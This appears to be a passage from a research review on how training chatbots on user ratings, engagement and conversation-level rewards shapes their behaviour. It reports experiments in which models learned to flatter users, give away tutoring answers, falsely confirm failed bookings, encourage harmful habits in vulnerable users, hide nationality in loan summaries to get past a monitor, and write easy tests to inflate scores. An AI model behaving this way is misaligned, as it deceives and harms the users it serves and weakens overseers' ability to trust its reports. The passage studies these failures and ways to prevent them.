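Even measures taken at about the same time can disagree. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people about their chats with other models. The scores people gave correlated only weakly with the sentiment of their interview answers. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the software that inferred the sentiment.

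### What questions cost the user

The argument that good collaboration lowers ratings has three premises: questions and disagreement take effort from the user, ratings reflect that effort immediately, and the benefit comes later or goes unnoticed. If all three are true, training on ratings will teach an assistant to stop asking questions and start agreeing with the user. Tutoring is a clear example. A student with homework due tomorrow asks for an answer, and the tutor asks what she has tried. She rates the conversation tonight, after twenty minutes of extra work, but the benefit comes in an exam three weeks later.

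*Is That Clear?* tested the effect of having an assistant ask questions, though not in tutoring. Its 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning an overnight trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before making a recommendation. The others got a recommendation straight away.

Participants said answering the questions took little extra effort, rating it 2.8 out of 7 on average, and only 17% rated it 5 or higher. They also found the questions useful, with average ratings of 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. They then spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation and 60 seconds evaluating it, while people who had answered no questions spent 81 seconds on each task. These times don't include answering the questions, so they don't show whether people saved time overall.

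However, these questions were unusually good. The researchers chose 18 of the 54 that GPT-5 wrote, and each offered two options with their advantages and drawbacks. When an assistant writes its own questions during a conversation, nobody selects the good ones, and the prompted Llama in CollabLLM's study made people slower. *Is That Clear?* also cites earlier research in which poor questions hindered people's searches. The premise about effort therefore seems to apply much more to bad questions than to good ones.

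People who had answered questions were also slightly more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7) and felt that it understood their needs better (5.4 against 4.9). The two groups rated the individual recommendations about the same. But everyone gave these ratings after seeing a recommendation, so asking questions could still lower ratings when raters compare single replies, as in the Berkeley study.

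Some of the benefit also appeared immediately. Participants asked for a change to suit their preferences after 11% of recommendations when they had answered questions, compared with 19% when they hadn't.

People who had answered questions were less likely to change or reject faulty recommendations. The researchers had made two of each person's three recommendations break a requirement in the brief. For example, one plan for the lock allowed two weeks for delivery when the brief required installation within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct ones (76% against 61%), so much of the difference came from a greater willingness to accept whatever the assistant proposed.

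Participants were also more likely to accept the recommendation when the mistake was in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about. They accepted it 60% of the time and pointed out the mistake 23% of the time, compared with 43% and 37% when the mistake was elsewhere. Someone who has said he wants to install the lock himself may see that the plan respects his choice and not check the delivery date. The experiment can't show whether the exchange made the matter feel settled or the personalised answer just looked right.

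The experiment gave both groups the same number of mistakes, but in ordinary use a good question should prevent some. Even so, the result points to a different problem from the one in the original argument. Ratings can overstate the value of questions, because people like being asked and then check less. An assistant trained on ratings of whole conversations might learn to ask questions whose answers make no difference.

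### Why people prefer agreement

Disagreement is a better example of collaboration conflicting with user satisfaction. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum.

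In the other experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to do the opposite, according to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

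After these live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at up to 2.0 points for being in the right and 1.5 for making amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one.

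Yet they preferred the agreeable replies. In the live chats, people rated the quality of these replies 0.46 points higher and their own willingness to use the model again 0.61 points higher. Many didn't recognise the flattery. They described the agreeable model as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the disapproving one that way. Making the reply warmer or more machine-like, or telling people that a human had written it, didn't change its effect on their judgements of the quarrel.

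The experiments compare approval with disapproval and have no neutral version because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as agreement. A model told to disapprove will do so even when the user is right. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right. The evidence that agreement served people badly is therefore stronger for the imagined quarrels, where forum members had judged who was at fault.

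An active collaborator would probably behave differently from both versions. Before giving a view, it might ask what the other person had said, and it might lose less approval than a model instructed to disapprove. The study measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether people were glad a month later that they had apologised, or sorry that they hadn't.

Still, the size of the preference should worry developers who train on ratings. The 0.46-point difference is nearly 8% of the range of a seven-point scale, while CollabLLM's gain in document ratings over its best baseline is just over 1% of its scale's range. The studies are too different for an exact comparison, but a policy trained only on ratings could probably gain more by agreeing with people than by collaborating well. This problem has already occurred in a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which OpenAI withdrew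 in 2025.

### A tutor that doesn't give the answer away

A tutor has to disappoint students more often, by withholding answers it could give at once. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this in maths, with Llama-3.1-8B playing the student. The two models held eight conversations about each problem they used from a training set of 10,000, and GRPO compared those eight conversations.

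After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times. A judge model read the conversation and gave four verdicts, two on whether the tutor had kept the answer back and two on whether its teaching was helpful. The reward was

r = share of correct attempts − λ × (1 if any verdict was negative, otherwise 0)

Suppose the student always succeeds when the model gives the answer away, and succeeds 60% of the time when it gives good hints. If success earns 1 and giving the answer away incurs a penalty λ, then giving it away earns 1 − λ and hinting earns 0.6 on average, so training favours hints once λ exceeds 0.4.

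The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems, with a judge from another model family. The solve rate below is how many percentage points the student's success rate rose after the conversation.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate | Answer given away |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
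| Trained, λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0, a specialised tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the answer in nine out of ten conversations. The reward was based on the whole conversation, but it still led to the wrong behavior because it didn't measure anything after the conversation and the problem were over. Rewarding results at the end of a conversation doesn't help much if the benefit comes later.

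The first step away from that extreme, a penalty of 0.5, cut giveaways by 64 points and reduced the rise in the solve rate by only 5.3 points. Raising the penalty to 0.75 cut giveaways by only another 14.5 points and reduced the rise by a further 5.6. After that the pattern is irregular. The tutor with λ = 1.25 did better on both measures than the one with λ = 1, so differences of a few points may reflect chance in training.

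Compared with the original model, though, every tutor trained with a penalty gave away fewer answers and raised the solve rate more. Teaching better and getting more problems solved began to conflict only after training had made the tutor good at both.

Tutors trained with low penalties also sometimes came close to giving the answer by reducing a problem to fragments such as "2+3=?", even when instructed not to. A student could then produce the answer by filling in the sum, without solving the problem.

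Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test of learning would come later and use different problems. Their student is a language model that doesn't change during training, so it can use what is in the conversation but can't remember a method next week. When the tutor gives away the answer, the rise in the solve rate mostly shows that the student can copy it.

The study doesn't measure satisfaction, and its set-up leaves out how real students show annoyance. Each conversation runs until the tutor ends it or it reaches a limit, so the student can't give up and ask another chatbot, as a real student with homework due tomorrow could. If the reward included students' satisfaction ratings, it would probably favour giving the answer away, as setting λ to zero does. Testing that prediction would require real students and an exam some weeks later.

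### Engagement as a separate target

Engagement is how much people use an assistant and how often they come back. It differs from satisfaction, since a user can be satisfied with one reply and leave, or stay for ten turns because the assistant keeps getting things wrong.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained directly for engagement at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They used records of user conversations to train a reward model to predict whether a user would send enough further messages after a reply, typically two. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

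Like the multiturn-aware reward, this method scores a reply by what happens later in the conversation, but it rewards longer conversations, whereas CollabLLM penalises them. In tests on the live app, it lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

A 30-day test compared reward models that predicted different things. A "retry" here means the user asked the chatbot to replace its reply. The figures are relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

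| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought back twice as many additional users as rewarding longer conversations did. Even a company that cares only about engagement therefore has to choose whether it wants longer conversations or more returning users. Star ratings were a poor substitute for either signal. About 84% of rated messages got the maximum of four stars, and reward models trained on the ratings lengthened conversations by only 1 to 10%.

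Users also reacted to small inconveniences. Delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and delaying them by two seconds shortened them by 6%. This supports the premise that people's reactions reflect inconvenience immediately, at least in an entertainment app. The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with some results still given as "X%", but the figures quoted here are complete.

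Longer conversations can be a warning sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from people, many of them heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. These are correlations, and people who were already deeply involved may have both prompted such messages and kept talking. But rewarding a model for conversation length would reinforce these messages whether or not they cause longer conversations.

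An assistant can also seek engagement through questions and offers that look collaborative. In *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, the developers had a model write six questions the user could ask next, and instructed it to write ones that would make people want to keep using the chatbot. Some offers are useful, such as timing the finished three-minute speech, but an assistant that offers a poem, a slide show and a second speech is probably just extending the conversation.

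*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a judge model to detect such behaviour. The judge's instructions list cliffhangers, unfinished topics that give the user a reason to return, remarks that make people feel guilty for being away, and invitations to come back that are unrelated to a task. They also list withholding information that the assistant could give at once, which good tutors do routinely. To allow for such cases, the instructions cover only tactics that go beyond what the user asked for, but a tutor's hints could still be flagged when a student has asked for the answer. A judge can't reliably distinguish teaching from manipulation without information about the conversation's purpose.

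In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's real interest. A developer with this policy can still undermine it by rewarding length or return visits during training.

### How the weights decide

When a reward combines task success with a user's rating, the weights determine which behaviour wins. Suppose conversation A scores 0.6 on the task and 0.9 on the rating, while B scores 0.9 and 0.5. A could be the long speech with praise, and B the short one that the man didn't ask for. If the task has a weight of 1 and the rating a weight of w, the totals are

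A: 0.6 + 0.9w

B: 0.9 + 0.5w

With w = 0.5, B scores higher, by 1.15 to 1.05. With w = 1, A scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.4. They tie at w = 0.75, which is B's lead on the task (0.3) divided by A's lead on the rating (0.4). At that point the rating has 43% of the total weight, so a developer can give the task more weight than the rating and still train the less useful behaviour.

If a developer replaced CollabLLM's interactivity rating with a user's, keeping its weight of 1, training would prefer A.

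Only the differences between scores matter here, so a simulated user affects the choice if it inflates ratings for agreeable replies more than for others, but not if it inflates every rating equally. If it raised A's rating from 0.9 to 1, training would favor A once the weight exceeded 0.6.

A developer can also require a behaviour instead of weighing it against other goals. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fixed the reward at −1 whenever a verdict was negative, however well the student did. The tutor trained this way gave the answer away in 5.3% of conversations but raised the solve rate by only 12.6 points. A tutor trained with the ordinary penalty of 1.5 gave the answer away about as often and raised the solve rate by 21.2 points. When the stricter tutor could plan in hidden text before each reply, it raised the solve rate by 20.5 points and gave the answer away in 6.9% of conversations, so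 the rule itself may not have been the main cause of the smaller gain. A tutor trained without the solve rate in its reward rarely gave the answer away but raised the solve rate by only 7.6 points.

Changing the weights cannot fix a task score that doesn't measure the real benefit. The tutor trained with λ = 0 got no reward for student ratings, yet it still learned to hand over answers. For a tutor, the task score would need to include a later test on new problems. For a general assistant, a developer could ask a sample of users a week later whether the result had been useful, then choose weights that give higher rewards to the conversations those users valued in hindsight. This would require far fewer delayed ratings than collecting one for every training conversation.

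## How rewarding users' reactions can teach deception

Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error that the customer can't see. If the assistant admits the failure, she is disappointed and gives it a thumbs down. If it tells her the booking went through, she gives it a thumbs up and finds out at the airport that she has no booking, long after the developer has recorded her rating.

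A developer can end up training an assistant to lie in this way without wanting to, if three premises hold:

1. The reward depends on the user's reaction.
2. In some conversations, misleading the user improves that reaction more easily than helping does.
3. Training finds the misleading replies and makes them more likely.

The first premise doesn't hold when the reward depends on a checked result. A program that looks up whether the seat is reserved gives no reward for a false confirmation, however pleased the customer is. Training methods vary considerably in how much they rely on such checks.

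| What decides the reward | Methods | What a lie to the user can gain |
|---|---|---|
| A check against the user's hidden goal | KB-InfoBot, AssistanceZero | Nothing by itself |
| A check, plus a judge model or simulated user | CollabLLM, the agent trained by Sun and colleagues | Something, through the second part |
| A model that reads the conversation | REFUEL, MTPO's teaching test, the Berkeley assistants | Credit for claims the reader can't verify |
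| The user's own reaction | The assistant trained by Naous and colleagues, Chai's chatbots, Cursor's live training | Potentially the full reward |

With CollabLLM, for example, a lie could impress the judge of interactivity or persuade the simulated user to stop early and save tokens. A checked result protects users only if it measures something they want. In the MTPO study, the car-selling program's reward was the sale price, so a lie that raised the price would have increased the reward.

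### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built situations where the first two premises hold and tested the third. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of these situations.

In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from the user's point of view on a scale from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. An algorithm called KTO, which learns from individually labelled replies instead of pairs, then made the model more likely to give replies like those with a thumbs up and less likely to give replies like those with a thumbs down. The updated model was used in the next round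 of conversations.

| Setting | Turns | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Feels drawn to a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 2 | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | 2 | Can't decide whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
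| Politics | 1 | Reveals an opinion in a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned them too. KTO can only reinforce what the model happens to write, so occasional bad replies from a mostly well-behaved model were evidently enough for these behaviours to develop.

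The experiment can't show how often the second premise holds in real life, because the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and made the feedback easy to game. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The conversations were also too short to test training over a long exchange.

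Williams and colleagues did not study real users, partly for ethical reasons. They point instead to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which included a study with people and found that ordinary RLHF could lead models to mislead evaluators into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions.

### Picking out the vulnerable users

Most people seeking help with an addiction would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users, only some of whom responded well to harmful encouragement. The model saw background notes describing these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

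Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, a restaurant owner told a model trained with 10% vulnerable users that he was exhausted and tempted to take methamphetamine to get through his shifts. When the notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take it. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it challenged his belief that he needed the drug.

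The selection method may have helped such a small group have so much influence. If training selects a sixteenth (about 6%) of all conversations pooled together, a 2% minority could supply up to a third of the positive examples. Real feedback could have a similar bias if the people who click a feedback button are unusual.

The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the notes didn't describe them as "gullible". In another version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned that users who liked red would reward bad advice. In a third, neither the notes nor the opening message distinguished the two groups, so the model had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. Half of the users were vulnerable. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with them and 20% of its conversations with the others.

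When the clues were faint, the model struggled to tell users apart in one turn but had no trouble with two. The questions an active collaborator asks to find out what a user wants could also help it find out what the user will believe, so better conversational skills make a badly chosen reward more dangerous.

### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. It had little effect on the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

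The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the conversations that passed the filter were mostly harmless, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter often missed this subtler tactic, even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deceptive. A reward that checked whether the user had received either a ticket or an honest report of the failure would give the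 tactic no credit.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for sycophancy, offers some support for this pessimism about filtering. It cites two studies from the same year in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic. One study used DPO and the other used supervised fine-tuning. *FIGS* concludes that no fix at the training stage is yet established.

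Standard tests might not reveal the problem either. The models in the thumbs-up experiment often scored about the same as before on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared. Mixing in safety data improved some scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. A general benchmark contains few of the cues that trigger behaviour aimed at a small group, so developers need to test with the kinds of users that appeared in training.

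Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect deception. When Williams and colleagues told a trained model to reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by claiming that it would benefit the user. Training had rewarded only the replies, but the reasoning had changed too. These observations come from reading examples, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

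### OpenAI's withdrawn update

The best-documented case in a widely used product came five months later, with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

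The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable replies.

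This fits the three premises, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures showing how much the ratings contributed. It also reported that the model had drifted towards pleasing people in general, with no sign that it had learned to pick out vulnerable users.

OpenAI gave more detail about why nobody stopped the release. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' positive response. An A/B test based on users' approval can't independently check a model trained to win that approval, because the better the model learns to game the ratings, the better its test results look.

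OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when its metrics look good. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction helps if users eventually discover what was wrong with the advice, but a user who never discovers it may stay satisfied for years.

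### Giving way over many turns

A user who disagrees can press the point repeatedly in a long conversation, and each message gives the assistant another chance to give in.

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested this with mostly scripted users. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) challenged three fairly small models on their answers to multiple-choice questions. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 29% after one challenge to 5% after seven. Guessing among the ten options would have scored 10%, so the user was steering the model towards wrong answers. Instructing the models not to agree with a claim just because the user had made it did little to help.

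Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models over five turns and found mixed evidence on whether training models to be assistants increases sycophancy, although they concluded that it does. They compared six open models before and after such training. Five of the six gave way sooner afterwards on questions that assumed a stereotype, but four of the six held out longer on questions with a false factual premise.

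Users in newer tests adapt to what the assistant says. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a confidently mistaken user for up to 25 turns, choosing a new argument each time from a menu of 24 tactics, most of them fallacies. The conversation ended if the assistant "collapsed", meaning it stated the user's false belief as a general truth. The table shows how many of 100 conversations of each kind had ended in collapse by turns 5 and 25.

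| Model | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

For each model, the figures for false facts include between two and eight cases in which the model didn't initially give the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own results should be read with some caution, although a human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample of 100.

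A total like this can only rise as a conversation continues, so it doesn't show that models become more likely to give way with each turn. GPT-5.6 Terra gave way on 25 of the false facts in the first five turns. In the next five it gave way on 27% of the remaining ones, and in each later block of five on only 11 to 17% of those still left. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell even more, to 7%. The models probably gave way on the easier cases first, and more turns mainly gave the user more chances to succeed.

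One conversation was about whether traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, then agreed with the user on the twelfth turn. In its reasoning just before that reply, the model described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of the reply. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the collapses they analysed. More knowledge wouldn't fix those cases, because the models already had the relevant facts.

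Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. Pulipaka and colleagues object that *SPINE* is close to continuous cross-examination, and their own simulated users send five messages in more ordinary situations. The researchers also score two kinds of failure separately: giving way to pressure, and keeping to the facts while ignoring what the user is going through. The eight models they tested tended to give way, but became cold when told to put accuracy first.

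Their scoring also penalises an assistant that refuses to change its mind when it should. If the man with the Saturday speech simply insists on fifteen minutes, the assistant should keep reminding him of the three-minute limit. If he says the host has given him a longer slot, it should write the longer speech. A reward that penalised every change of position would train the assistant to insist on the three-minute limit even in the second case.

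More turns don't always produce more sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that can interpret images and found that, on every dataset except one, sycophantic reasoning was less common under pressure over several turns than under pressure in a single message. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the odds of sycophantic reasoning were about 2.4 times as high under pressure over several turns.

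These benchmarks test finished models, so they don't show the effect of training on whole conversations, which would depend on the reward. If the reward were a rating from the stubborn user in *SPINE*, a policy would probably learn to agree early to avoid the argument. If the reward came from checking the final answer, the policy would learn to hold its position.

### Whether a longer horizon helps honesty

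Training that looks further ahead can make a lie less attractive, because the user has more time to discover it. Suppose a false booking confirmation earns 1 point now. It earns another point later if the customer doesn't find out, and loses a point if she does. Honesty earns nothing at first, because she is disappointed, and 1 point later, when the assistant finds her another flight. If the probability of discovery is d, the lie is worth

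1 + (1 − d) − d = 2 − 2d

on average. Honesty is worth 1, so the lie pays when d is less than one half. A next-turn reward favours the lie whatever d is, since it compares 1 point with none. Looking ahead corrects this only when the customer is more likely than not to find out before scoring ends.

In many cases the user won't discover the error during the conversation. CollabLLM looks two turns ahead, but the customer discovers the problem at the airport, and the man with the speech discovers his on Saturday. Looking ten turns ahead wouldn't help either of them. It would help with a program that the user runs during the conversation, because the error would appear within minutes.

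A longer horizon also gives the policy time to conceal the lie. Suppose d is 0.6, so the lie is worth 0.8, less than honesty. If the assistant later reduces d to 0.3 by adding that confirmation emails sometimes take two days, the lie and the excuse together are worth 1.4. Unlike a next-turn reward, a conversation-level reward gives the policy a reason to prepare such an excuse in advance.

There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce clearly more harm than training over one or two. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. Their booking setting would be a good place to test this with a more stable method, by varying the turn on which the customer learns she has no ticket.

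### Showing the rater what happened

Hindsight feedback gives the user a chance to discover a lie before rating the conversation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a rating given straight after a conversation is a prediction of how things will turn out, and that the assistant can influence this prediction. Their method simulates the user's decision and its consequences before asking for the rating. In the booking example, this would raise d to 1 and reduce the value of the lie to zero.

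The main test was a simulated shop. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature got −1. A customer who bought a suitable product got the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest cost $400 gave 0.8. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes.

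When the researchers trained Llama models on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell. One of these models claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The model trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the options had it.

Two hundred people then tried the shop, half with each version of a Llama-3-8B chatbot. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could also return the product, and the regret rate is based on these returns.

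| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so an ordinary A/B test would have missed the difference. The customers were people, but they chose from a few set actions, such as asking about a feature or the price, and the chatbot's answers were written in advance. The reported comparison also doesn't include an untrained chatbot, so it shows hindsight training's advantage over training on immediate ratings better than its total benefit.

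Honesty carried over partly to other tests. On a set of hallucination tests, average accuracy was 0.50 after hindsight training, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. A sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

The drawback is that somebody has to simulate the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation won't encourage deception as long as they don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. This condition is easy to meet in the shop, where the television's resolution is listed in a table. It is harder to meet for a speech, because the simulator has to predict how the party will go from what the assistant wrote, and persuasive writing could distort that prediction. The researchers also acknowledge that outcomes involving many stages may need more adaptive simulation.

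### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Researchers at Google DeepMind take almost the opposite approach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes one action to make a later action score better than it deserves. The false confirmation followed by the excuse about emails is an example. Their method rewards each step by itself:

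- **Ordinary reinforcement learning** maximises the reward for this step plus the expected rewards for later steps.
- **MONA** maximises the reward for this step plus an overseer's approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

The overseer gives this approval without seeing what happens next, so a reply that sets up a later deception earns no extra reward if the deception succeeds. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

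In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The version trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

In another, the model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided each one from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored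 about as well as possible without that information.

The model's habit of hinting at nationalities instead of naming them probably came from earlier training. It looked like an attempt to evade a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers once reversed the penalty by mistake, rewarding such mentions, and the model still used hints.

The third test was a small grid world where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. It could earn another point by blocking the camera that would have ended the game and then pushing in a second box. Only the agents that looked more than one step ahead learned this trick. This is direct evidence that a longer horizon can encourage cheating, though the setting was very simple and had no user to deceive.

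Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's opinion with a simulation. A frozen model completed the loan decision, and they used the result as the approval score. The hidden hints returned because the model being trained learned which summaries influenced the frozen model. The researchers cite this as a warning about hindsight feedback. It also applies to CollabLLM's simulated turns, since a policy could learn to exploit GPT-4o-mini's habits. The danger is smaller in maths and code than in tasks where a judge supplies most of the score.

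MONA also has a drawback for collaboration, because its overseer has to recognise a useful question without seeing where it leads. Single-turn ratings were poor at this in the experiment by Zhang, Knox and Choi, but an overseer asked specifically to predict a question's usefulness might do better. In the grid world, even quite inaccurate approval was enough for good results, provided the researchers adjusted how many steps the agent looked ahead.

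MONA also doesn't prevent lies that work within a single reply, such as the false booking confirmation. The MONA paper acknowledges this, and it didn't recommend the method for early 2025 systems because the method sacrifices some performance to prevent a danger the paper considered limited at the time. Hindsight feedback does address single-reply lies, as long as the simulated outcome exposes them. The two methods can't simply be combined, because hindsight feedback relies on outcomes and MONA's approval has to exclude them. For a shopping or booking assistant, where a database holds the relevant facts, hindsight feedback looks like the better choice, and checking the database directly would be even simpler.
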